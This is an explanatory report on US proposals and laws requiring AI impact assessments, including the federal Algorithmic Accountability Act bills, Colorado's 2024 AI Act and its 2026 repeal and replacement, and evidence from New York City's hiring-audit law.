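# Mandatory AI impact assessments in US law: the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Colorado AI Act

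## What an AI impact assessment is and how the idea reached US legislatures

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system affects people. A company or public agency conducts it before using the system, during use, or both. Since 2019, American lawmakers have tried to require these studies for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Congress has never passed a bill requiring them. Colorado's legislature passed one in 2024 but repealed it two years later, before the requirement took effect.

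Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for forty jobs and buys software that reads the résumés and ranks the applicants. Recruiters interview from the top of the list down until they have filled the jobs. Someone assessing the software would ask how the employer sifted applications before, and whose career records the vendor used to build the ranking. They would test, before launch and again afterwards, whether highly ranked people turn out to be good at the job, and whether the ranking works as well for women as for men and for applicants of fifty as for applicants of twenty-five. They would also check whether rejected applicants can find out about the ranking, correct an error in their file or appeal to a person. Finally, they would ask what the employer will do about any harm that turns up, which may include not using the software for some jobs.

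Most of these questions follow the list in the 2022 federal bill, which the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022) summarises. The office conceded that nobody had yet settled what counts as "good enough" in an impact assessment, so the bill would also have required companies to record which parts they could not complete and why.

One reason to make companies assess their own systems is that the people harmed often don't know it happened. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a charge that the American Civil Liberties Union filed against Facebook in September 2018, alleging that one of the company's advertising tools let employers show ads for roofing and driving jobs only to men. The group's lawyer explained that "you don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," which made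 it hard to identify plaintiffs.

### Developers, deployers and the decisions at stake

The vendor in the hiring example is a developer, a business that builds an AI system or substantially modifies one. The employer is a deployer, a business that uses an AI system to make consequential decisions or to help make them. Colorado's 2024 law used both terms, and the New Mexico Legislature has posted the law's definitions among its papers. The National Law Review pointed out that employers might not build such tools but will almost certainly be deployers in hiring. Neither business can write the whole assessment alone, because the vendor knows how it built the ranking and the employer knows who applied and who got the job.

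A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to jobs, credit, housing, health care and the like. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) lists eight areas: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the 2024 law, omits legal services from its list. The federal bills of 2022 and later use the term "critical decision" and add a few areas, such as utilities and family planning.

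Colorado's 2024 law called an AI system "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The 2026 law instead uses the term "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the term covers technology that processes personal data and produces predictions, scores, rankings or other output for use in decisions about individuals. This includes software that ranks applicants.

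Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group more than others, even if unintentionally. If the ranking software selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women for interviews, the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. The gap does not by itself prove that the employer broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination, an employer can argue that the tool is job-related and necessary to the business. It may still lose if the applicants identify a less discriminatory alternative that it refused to adopt. Colorado's 2024 law used the term "algorithmic discrimination" for unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a protected trait, that results from using an AI system.

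### The environmental model

The oldest model for AI impact assessments is the environmental impact statement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, a federal agency planning a major action that would significantly affect the environment must study those effects before committing to the action. The agency describes the likely harm and the alternatives, including doing nothing, and the public can comment on a draft.

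An agency may approve a project despite the damage described in its statement, as long as it has examined that damage properly. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that the act prescribes a procedure, not a particular result. Opponents can sue, arguing that the agency did not examine the damage properly, and a judge who agrees can delay the work until the agency does. In 2025 the Supreme Court made such challenges harder by telling lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much a statement must cover.

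*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) says that environmental impact statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but that they have made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informed the public. The evidence for these benefits is fairly soft, because it comes from earlier scholarship on what many people in and around the agencies believe, not from a comparison of rivers or forests with and without the procedure.

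A legislature that copies environmental impact assessments but omits the right to challenge them in court may leave out the more important part. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that the public's ability to sue over environmental assessments sets a minimum standard of diligence, because it holds both the regulator and the builder accountable. They doubt that this carries over easily to algorithms. American courts usually require a plaintiff with an individual injury, whereas the harm from a biased system begins in data about a whole group. Robert Williams could sue after Detroit police wrongly arrested him in a case involving facial recognition, because the arrest was an individual injury. Nobody can sue simply because a developer trained such a system on skewed data. An applicant who suspects a ranking tool but cannot show what it did to her would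 face the same barrier.

### The European data protection model

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is closer to the hiring example. It requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people when it is the basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. American drafters later used almost the same wording about effects to define consequential decisions.

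The organisation has to describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out how it will address them. If the risk remains high despite those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the national data protection authority before proceeding. The assessment itself does not prohibit the processing, but the authority can ban it outright. This is a stronger check than under the American environmental statute, where the agency that wrote the impact statement makes the final decision, however damning the findings.

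Europe's model is less open. Reisman and colleagues note that private companies as well as public bodies must carry out data protection assessments, but that they do not share them with the public, and that outside researchers have no built-in right to review the system. An applicant whom the software ranked 1,900th would probably never read its assessment.

### The 2018 proposal for public agencies

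Reisman and colleagues published their own version on 9 April 2018 through the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI. They called it the algorithmic impact assessment and meant it for government bodies such as police forces, school districts and courts. It combined an advance study, like the one in an environmental impact statement, with several rights for outsiders.

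The agency would first publish its definition of an "automated decision system". It would then disclose each system it used or wanted to use, including the system's purpose, reach and timetable. It would assess each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, explain how it planned to address what it found, and propose a way for outside researchers to examine the system once it was running. For a new system, the agency would have to do all of this before making its final decision. The public could comment, and could go to an oversight body or a court if the agency hid a system or assessed one poorly. The agency would repeat the process regularly, for example every two years.

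Part of the design was a response to a recent scandal. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given the New Orleans police its platform for free, so the arrangement bypassed the ordinary purchasing process and was less visible to the city council. After reporters exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted every system assessed, however the agency acquired it. They also wanted the public to be able to stop a system that failed the communities it affected, which goes well beyond what the environmental act allows.

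They saw two difficulties that have recurred in every later attempt. The first was defining which systems to assess. An agency should not have to assess a word processor's spell-checker, but a narrow definition could miss the software that assigns children to schools. They left each agency to write its own definition and defend it in public. The second was that, without oversight, officials could treat an assessment as a formality, so they included the comment period and the right to challenge.

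Governments took up the general idea. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Canada came to require a checklist-style assessment from its own agencies that use algorithms. Lawmakers in Washington instead aimed the idea at private companies.

### From agencies to companies

On 10 April 2019, a year and a day after the AI Now proposal, Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Representative Yvette Clarke led the effort in the House. In his floor statement, Wyden (2019) said that algorithms could now determine whether Americans got a job or a mortgage, and that companies and the government were doing far too little to find out whether their systems discriminated. The bill's official title reflects European influence by calling for "data protection impact assessments" alongside assessments of automated decision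 systems. *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (Barbanel, 2019) also describes the bill as influenced by the GDPR.

The idea lost some of its force when it was applied to private business. A city can refuse to sign a contract unless the vendor shows how it tested its software, and Reisman and colleagues had counted on that leverage to get past claims of trade secrecy. People outside a private employer have no contract to withhold. Wyden's summary of the bill's four main components also contains no comment period or public right of challenge, and the bill relies on a regulator instead.

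For the federal bills, that regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can investigate a company, demand records and obtain orders that bind the company's future conduct, but it can generally seek fines only for violating such an order or a specific rule. It has no jurisdiction over banks or most nonprofits.

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, who usually enforces its consumer-protection statute and can investigate businesses and sue them for penalties and court orders. Colorado's legislature gave its attorney general exclusive authority to enforce both the 2024 law and its replacement. Penalties under the new law can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

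### The bills and laws since 2019

Wyden and Clarke have reintroduced the federal bill three times, and it has never left committee. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *US SB1108* (2019) lists the first Senate bill as dead in committee with two Democratic sponsors. Its *US HB6580* (2022) shows that the 2022 House bill also died in committee, with forty Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. Akin Gump's *Democratic Lawmakers Reintroduce Bicameral Algorithmic Accountability Bill* (2023) announced the 2023 bills, of which the House version reached a subcommittee. Wyden introduced the current Senate bill in June 2025 (LegiScan, *US SB2164*, 2025), and the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025) announced the House companion that September. Both were still in committee in late summer 2026.

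Colorado acted faster, passing its AI law in 2024 and repealing it two years later. The House passed the original law by 41 to 22 and the Senate gave its final approval by 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Legislators postponed the law's start in a 2025 special session, as the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) explains. In May 2026, the House voted for repeal by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, much wider margins than those for the original law.

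| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2019 | Wyden and Booker introduce the first Algorithmic Accountability Act in the Senate | Wyden |
| 3 February 2022 | Second version reaches the House | LegiScan |
| 21 September 2023 | Sponsors announce the third version in both chambers | Akin Gump |
| 17 May 2024 | Colorado's governor signs SB 24-205, with duties due to start on 1 February 2026 | Colorado General Assembly |
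| 25 June 2025 | Fourth federal version reaches the Senate | LegiScan |
| 28 August 2025 | Colorado's governor signs SB 25B-004, moving the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 | Colorado Legislative Council Staff |
| 19 September 2025 | Fourth federal version reaches the House | Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado's governor signs SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the 2024 provisions | Colorado General Assembly |
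| 1 January 2027 | Duties under the replacement law begin | Colorado General Assembly |

Three positions have emerged over these seven years. The sponsors of the federal bills want companies to assess their systems and report to a federal regulator. If the employer with the 2,000 applications were large enough to be covered, it would have to study its ranking software and send the FTC a summary report containing a prescribed part of the full assessment.

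In 2024, Colorado's legislators treated the assessment as evidence of reasonable care. The employer would have kept the assessment in its own files. If the attorney general had sued over discrimination, an employer that had completed the assessment and the law's other steps would have received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which means the court would have accepted that the employer took reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

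In 2026 the same legislature dropped assessments in favour of notice and human review. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the impact assessment among the duties lawmakers removed. From 1 January 2027 the employer must tell applicants about the software and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what part it played. Rejected applicants can correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider. Discrimination law still applies to the employer, but the new act does not require it to check beforehand whether the software ranks women below men.

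## The case for assessments reported to a federal regulator: the Algorithmic Accountability Act

Wyden, Booker and Clarke argue mainly that nobody outside the companies knows enough about automated decisions. Senator Wyden's office writes in *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), its summary of the third bill, that consumers and regulators "lack insight" into where companies have automated critical decisions. A regulator that doesn't know which lenders use a scoring model cannot sensibly choose which of them to investigate.

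The office gives two cases in which it thinks testing would have reduced the harm. *Wired* had reported on a system that caused some patients to lose their pain medication because it counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. A lawsuit alleged that a tenant-screening system disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic renters because it relied on credit history and ignored their housing vouchers. A check of real cases should catch the pet error. The tenant-screening problem is harder to catch because a vendor may sincerely believe that credit history predicts unpaid rent. An assessment would have helped only if someone had compared results by race or talked to voucher holders.

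The sponsors also present assessment as a milder option than new agencies, "burdensome licensing regimes" or broad new categories of liability. The comparison with licensing is fair, since a company would have to file a report before launching a system but would not have to wait for approval. The comparison with liability is mostly fair too. The bill penalises a company that fails to assess its system, report on it or try to fix it, but does not outlaw discriminatory results, which other statutes already cover. When Wyden introduced the first version in 2019, he told the Senate that he wanted only to make companies "take a hard look at their own technologies", not to hinder the adoption of algorithms.

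Wyden also wants to find out what later laws should require. He said that policymakers need this information to "set the rules of the road", according to *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), published by Representative Clarke's office. Clarke put more weight on prevention, saying that large companies could no longer "turn a blind eye" to the harm their systems do, intended or not. The bill is better suited to informing later laws than to preventing harm.

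### The 2019 bill and its replacement

The first version of the bill would have directed the FTC to write rules requiring large companies to assess their high-risk automated systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and to assess separately how well they protected personal data. Companies would also have had to address the problems they found. But the bill let each company decide whether to publish its assessments and did not require companies to send them to the FTC, so the agency would have learned little from them.

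The sponsors rewrote the bill after talking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups, according to Representative Clarke's office. The 2022 version dropped the separate data protection assessment and extended the duty to smaller vendors. It also added reports to the FTC, a public repository and more staff to handle them. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) repeats the 2022 text with only drafting corrections, so the description below fits both.

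### Which companies the bill covers

Suppose a finance company with $60 million in annual receipts makes personal loans. It buys a model for scoring applicants, and the vendor has $6 million in annual receipts. Loan officers used to decide by reading each file, and now they mostly follow the score.

The bill covers the lender. It applies to a company that uses an automated system to make critical decisions and meets any of three tests: average annual receipts above $50 million, an equity value above $250 million, or use of identifying data on more than a million people, households or devices to build or run such systems. A subsidiary is also covered if a company that meets one of the tests substantially owns or controls it. A company that falls below the thresholds stays covered for three years.

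The threshold for vendors is lower, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, but it applies only if the vendor expects a customer big enough to meet one of the tests that apply to the lender. The $6 million vendor has duties because its customer is a $60 million lender, and would have none if it sold only to small lenders. The lender must tell the vendor that it is a covered company, so that the vendor can tell whether it has duties under the Act.

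A bank of the same size would not be covered, because the FTC has no jurisdiction over banks. Its vendor might still be covered, because the vendor's duty depends on the customer's size and the size tests contain no reference to jurisdiction. The sponsors may not have intended that result.

The definition of an automated decision system covers any software or process whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision, which would include a spreadsheet that adds up points as well as a machine-learning model. Critical decisions include those about cost and terms, so the lender would have to assess how the score affects interest rates as well as refusals.

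### The thirteen tasks

Section 4 of the bill lists thirteen things a company must do in an assessment, "to the extent possible" and where the FTC decides they apply. These requirements fall into six groups.

| Subject | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The decision | Evaluate the process that the system replaces; consider limiting or prohibiting some uses |
| Testing | Test privacy protections; test performance, including differences between groups |
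| People affected | Record consultations; evaluate notice, opt-outs, explanations and appeals; identify likely harms and ways to reduce them |
| Records | Document the data; log key dates and responsible teams; list the tasks that proved infeasible, with reasons |
| Capacity | Train staff; identify tools, data or standards that would improve the system or the assessment |
| Anything else | Carry out any further study that the FTC considers appropriate |

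Much of this is record-keeping that a careful company might do anyway. Four duties ask for more.

The lender must evaluate the old process before it launches the new one, which includes describing how loan officers decided, recording any known harm or failure, and explaining why it needs the model. This evaluation can support using the model. If officers already turned down older applicants too often, a model with a smaller gap would be an improvement, and a study of the model alone would miss it.

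It must also test for differential performance, meaning whether the system works worse for some groups than for others. The bill names race, colour, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, alone or in combination. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of a set of approved borrowers will default, and 5% of those under forty do but only 3% of those over sixty. The model overstates the risk of lending to older people, so the lender is probably overcharging some of them and rejecting others who would have repaid. Wrongful rejections are harder to measure, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

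Testing for differences by race is harder than testing by age, because federal credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race outside mortgage lending. The lender would have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. The bill allows for such estimates, giving ZIP codes as an example, but requires the test only for characteristics on which the company has information. It also doesn't specify which measure the company should use or how large a gap is too large. A lender could choose a measure that makes its model look good, although it would have to describe its method.

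The third demanding duty is to "meaningfully consult" the company's own staff and independent outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups, as often as necessary and to the extent possible. An independent audit is one way to do this, but the bill does not require one. The lender could instead show the model to a group that represents older borrowers and ask for comments, though the group would have no veto. The lender would have to record what the group saw, whether any money changed hands, which recommendations it adopted, and why it rejected the rest.

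The bill's toughest wording covers harms that a company leaves in place. If the lender finds that its model overcharges older borrowers and keeps using it unchanged, it must write down the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" that justifies doing so and why it cannot serve that interest in another way. American courts use the phrase "compelling interest" when deciding whether a government may treat people differently by race. That test is ordinarily very hard to satisfy, and it is harder than the one an employer faces under Title VII. Under the bill, however, the company writes the justification for its own files and can keep using the model without a judge or official accepting it.

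### Who would see the results

The bill divides the information into three tiers. The company keeps the full assessment, which the bill requires it to retain for three years after it stops using the system. (The sponsors' guide, from the Office of Senator Baldwin, says five.) The company sends the FTC a summary report before deploying a new system and every year after that. The FTC then puts a "limited subset" of each report into a public repository that anyone can search and download, and updates the repository every quarter.

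The lender and the vendor would each file reports. Because the bill defines "deploy" to include offering a product for sale, the vendor's first report would be due before it puts the model on the market. The lender's would be due before it scores its first real applicant.

As in the hiring example, neither the lender nor the vendor could write a complete assessment alone. The bill instructs the FTC to consider that a company may need information from its supplier, but it does not order the vendor to provide it. A company that cannot get the information may record that as a reason for not completing a task. The FTC's rules would have to prevent a lender from buying an opaque model and then using its ignorance of how the model works as an excuse.

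For the lender, the three tiers would look like this:

| Information | Lender's files | Required in the FTC summary | Required in the public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's name and the decision it automates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of the model's data | Yes | Yes | Where possible |
| Measures of performance | Yes | Yes | Type of measure only, where possible |
| Test results, including the gap for older borrowers | Yes | Yes | No |
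| Likely harms and steps taken to reduce them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for leaving a harm in place | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders' recommendations that the lender rejected | Yes | No | No |
| How to contest a decision | Yes | Yes, if there is a way | Link, if there is one |

The FTC could add items to either list. Unless it does, a borrower who looked up the lender would learn that it uses a model to approve and price personal loans, roughly where the data comes from, and that the lender tracks a measure such as default rates by age. She would not learn that the model overstates the risk of lending to people over sixty. The bill also gives her no right to appeal. The lender must assess how far it offers notice, an opt-out and a way to contest decisions, but it could truthfully report that it offers no opt-out.

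This weakens the sponsors' claim that the bill would help consumers "make informed choices", because a borrower can't choose between two lenders by which measures they use. Their claim about regulators is much stronger, because the FTC would receive every covered company's test results each year and could compare one lender's gap with another's. The FTC would also have to publish an annual report on broad trends, without naming companies, and share the summaries privately with federal standards and science officials and with the agencies that regulate each field.

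### Staff and timetable

The FTC would need staff to read these reports, so the bill creates a Bureau of Technology under a chief technologist, with at least 50 staff, and lets the FTC add 25 people to its enforcement division. It authorises whatever funding is necessary, but Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law. The FTC could also set guidelines on which systems a company should assess first, which matters for a business that runs hundreds of them.

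The FTC would have up to two years to write the rules, which would bind companies two years after that. If the 2022 bill had become law when it was introduced on 3 February 2022, companies might not have owed an assessment until February 2026, and the public might not have seen the repository until August 2026. The delay would give companies time to prepare and the FTC time to define terms the bill leaves vague, but software would go through several generations in the meantime.

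### The 2023 and 2025 versions

The later bills changed little. *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Wyden's office, emphasised that the bill applied to generative AI when companies use it for critical decisions. The 2022 definition already covered this use, since it includes any software whose output serves as a basis for such a decision. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2164, keeps the same assessment tasks, tiers of disclosure and means of enforcement.

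The one substantial change is in the House bill, H.R. 5511. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) refers to "certain algorithms", while the Senate bill refers to automated decision systems. According to Congress Docket's section-by-section summary, *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, the House bill applies to a "covered algorithm", meaning a computational process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques. Either bill would probably cover the lender's scoring model. A spreadsheet that adds up points for income and years in a job falls under the Senate bill but perhaps not the House one. The money and data thresholds, the 75 staff and the enforcement provisions are unchanged.

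Neither bill has left committee. LegiScan lists 31 sponsors for the House bill (*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025) and eight for the Senate bill, all Democrats. The 2023 Senate bill had twelve. If Congress doesn't enact the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Can companies grade themselves?

The obvious objection is that the lender would be assessing itself. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that an assessment depends on knowledge only the company has, so the company will always have some discretion over how to conduct it. Its wish to make money and avoid lawsuits will influence how it uses that discretion. A rigorous test might produce a document showing that the lender knew it was overcharging older borrowers, and their lawyers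 could demand that document in a discrimination suit, so a vaguer test would carry less risk.

Metcalf and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which a company must explain itself to somebody who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Under the bill, that would mainly be the FTC, which would judge the lender from a summary the lender wrote. The borrowers would not be part of the relationship.

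The bill's wording gives a reluctant company considerable leeway. The phrase "to the extent possible" qualifies the assessment tasks, the consultation and the summary report. The FTC may accept incomplete reports. Under a separate clause, the bill does not require a company to disclose any part of its assessment beyond the summary.

The bill contains safeguards. A company that finds a task infeasible must explain why in its summary report, so the FTC would at least see its reason. If the lender's assessment shows that its model is likely to do serious harm, the lender must try to eliminate or reduce that harm in a timely manner. Breaking the FTC's rules under the act would count as breaking a rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could then seek fines for a first offence if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The maximum fine is more than $50,000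 per violation.

A state attorney general, or another official the state authorises, could also enforce the act by suing in federal court on behalf of residents after notifying the FTC. The non-disclosure clause would probably not protect a company under investigation, because it limits only what the act itself requires. The bill preserves the FTC's other powers and the attorneys general's power to compel documents, so the FTC or an attorney general could demand the full assessment.

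These safeguards work better against a lender that skips the assessment than against one that does it badly. An investigator can easily prove that a report is missing, but proving that a test was too weak requires a standard for a good test, which the bill leaves the FTC to develop. The duty to reduce harm has the same weakness, since a lender whose cheap fix failed could say it had tried.

Selbst still thought assessments were worth requiring. He expected companies' incentives to make it difficult to prevent harm early, at least at first, but argued that the documents could still inform later policy even if companies did not fully comply. His argument supports Wyden's reason for the bill more than Clarke's. The FTC would learn even from a self-serving report that the lender uses a scoring model, whose model it is and what the lender chose to measure, and investigators could start from there.

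Some of the bill's supporters describe it in similarly modest terms. The civil rights group Color of Change called companies' own audits "a first step" in its 2022 endorsement, and EPIC welcomed a "critical baseline of understanding" of how companies use algorithms in *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). In December 2025, Clarke introduced a stronger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), which would prohibit discrimination by algorithm and let individuals sue. It would also require audits before deployment and every year afterwards, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2025). A borrower who suspected that her lender's assessment was a sham could complain to the FTC or a state attorney general, but she could not sue the lender under the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

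## The case for assessments as evidence of reasonable care: Colorado's 2024 law and similar state rules

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have let a deployer use its impact assessment as evidence of reasonable care, much as a supermarket can show a court its log of hourly floor checks if a customer slips.

Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel were the bill's main sponsors. A supporter quoted in the New Mexico Legislature's papers on the law described Coloradans as "totally in the dark" about software that helps decide who gets an apartment, insurance or a job. The supporter said the law, "if strengthened", should "shed a bit of light" on those decisions. EPIC counted the impact assessment among the law's "important safety and testing requirements".

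The best argument for the design is that a duty of care would have made businesses look for foreseeable discrimination before it caused harm. Discrimination law already applied to them, but it usually works after the harm, and only if somebody suspects discrimination. Selbst worried that an honest self-assessment can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Colorado offered companies some legal protection as an incentive to keep such a record.

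### The duty and the presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect Coloradans from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer would have had to comply with the law's whole section on deployers, and with any rules the attorney general had made, to earn a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

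Besides an assessment, that section required a deployer to have a risk management programme and review each system yearly. The deployer also had to notify people before a decision. After an adverse decision, it had to give them reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. A deployer that properly completed its assessment but did not offer appeals would have lost the presumption of reasonable care.

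The presumption of reasonable care probably gave companies less protection than it seems to. Someone who sues over a lack of care normally has to prove it, so the main benefit to companies was a list of steps that would count as reasonable care. The presumption also applied only to suits by the attorney general. A rejected job applicant could not have sued under the Colorado law but could still have sued under Title VII, where the employer could not have relied on the presumption.

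The assessment was compulsory all the same. Skipping it would have been a deceptive trade practice even if the system had harmed nobody.

### What the assessment had to contain

The deployer, or a contractor it hired, would have had to complete an assessment when it deployed a high-risk system, at least once a year afterwards, and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. An assessment done after such a modification would also have had to state how far the deployer's use of the system had matched the developer's intentions.

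Suppose a Colorado employer with 200 staff buys a tool that screens applications for warehouse jobs. In its first year, the tool passes 180 of 600 white applicants (30%) and 40 of 200 Hispanic applicants (20%). The Hispanic pass rate is 67% of the white pass rate, which is below the 80% threshold in the federal guidelines. With this many applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred.

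The law listed seven required contents. The employer's next yearly assessment might have covered them like this:

| Required content | What the employer might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, context and benefits | Screens warehouse applications; saves recruiters ten hours a week |
| Any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, its nature, and steps taken to reduce it | Passes 30% of white and 20% of Hispanic applicants; a rule about gaps in employment caused most of the difference, so we removed it |
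| Categories of input data, and the outputs | Work history and questionnaire answers; pass or fail |
| Categories of data used to customise the system, if any | Performance reviews of current warehouse staff |
| Any metrics used to evaluate performance, and known limitations | Share of hires who stay six months; no data on how rejected applicants would have done |
| Transparency measures | Notice on the application page |
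| Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | A recruiter checks a sample of rejections every month |

The second row matters most, and the employer could have written it very differently because the law set no metric or threshold. The employer could have reported the same results by saying that the tool rejected 80% of Hispanic applicants and 70% of white ones, which makes Hispanic applicants only 1.14 times as likely to be rejected.

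The employer could also have argued that the difference was not algorithmic discrimination, because the law's definition covered only *unlawful* differences. If the rule about employment gaps predicted job performance, the difference might have been lawful. The employer would therefore have needed a legal opinion as well as a calculation. It would also have had a reason to prefer a reassuring opinion, because a deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

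An employer might have tried to avoid comparing the system's results between groups. The law required a description of "any metrics used" but not this comparison, and it limited every item in the assessment to what the deployer reasonably knew or could obtain. That excuse would have been weak for a firm that had applicants' ethnicity on file, because the law also required a yearly review to ensure that the system was not discriminating. The attorney general could have required the comparison by making rules on the contents of assessments.

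Colorado's assessment was narrower than the federal bills' version, which also covers harms other than discrimination. A tool that rejected qualified applicants from every group equally would have raised little concern under Colorado's requirements.

The employer would have had to keep each assessment and its records for at least three years after last using the system. One assessment could have covered several comparable systems. An assessment made under another law would also have counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one Colorado required.

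### Developers, small employers and the attorney general

Colorado's law would have required developers to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, a description of how they had tested it for discrimination, and instructions for monitoring it. Developers would also have had to provide whatever else a deployer needed for its assessment, for instance through model cards, which are short documents describing what a model does and how well. The federal bills place no such requirement on vendors. Colorado's requirement was heavily qualified, though, because developers would have had to provide the material for assessments only "to the extent feasible" and could have withheld trade secrets.

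Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could have avoided the assessment, the risk management programme and the public statement about their systems. To qualify, they had to refrain from training the system on their own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and give consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had completed and passed on. As a result, a job applicant might have been able to read the developer's assessment at a 30-person firm but would have had no right to see one at a 200-person employer.

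The attorney general could have demanded that employer's assessment at any time, and the employer would have had 90 days to produce it. The document would then have been exempt from requests under the Colorado Open Records Act, and handing it over would not have waived attorney-client privilege. The public would have seen only a statement on the employer's website describing the types of high-risk system it used, how it managed the risk of discrimination and what information it collected, and that statement did not have to include the ratio of 0.67.

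### Evidence from New York City

The employer could have completed all seven rows, filed the document and changed nothing. Colorado repealed the duty before it took effect, so no company's behaviour under it can show how common this would have been. The nearest American evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which is stricter in requiring an outsider to do the testing and the employer to publish the results.

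The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool without a bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the results and notice to candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor calculates the same ratio of selection rates, so in New York the Colorado employer would have had to publish its 0.67, but it could have kept using the tool because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio either.

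For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for these documents in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. The sample included employers already known to have posted one, so the rate among employers generally may have been lower. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

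The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight may fall outside the rules. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but cannot tell how many of the rest should have.

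Colorado's definition was much broader than New York's. A system would have counted if its output assisted in a decision and could have altered the outcome, so employers could not have avoided the law by giving that output the same weight as other factors. The low New York count is therefore a poor forecast of how many Colorado employers would have written assessments.

One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York because of the law. A single reply is weak evidence that the law changes employers' behaviour, and dropping a tool helps applicants only if the replacement is fairer.

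The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Lawyers might well advise clients not to post audits, to avoid discrimination suits. Colorado's assessments would have been confidential, which might have made them franker but would have prevented outsiders from checking them.

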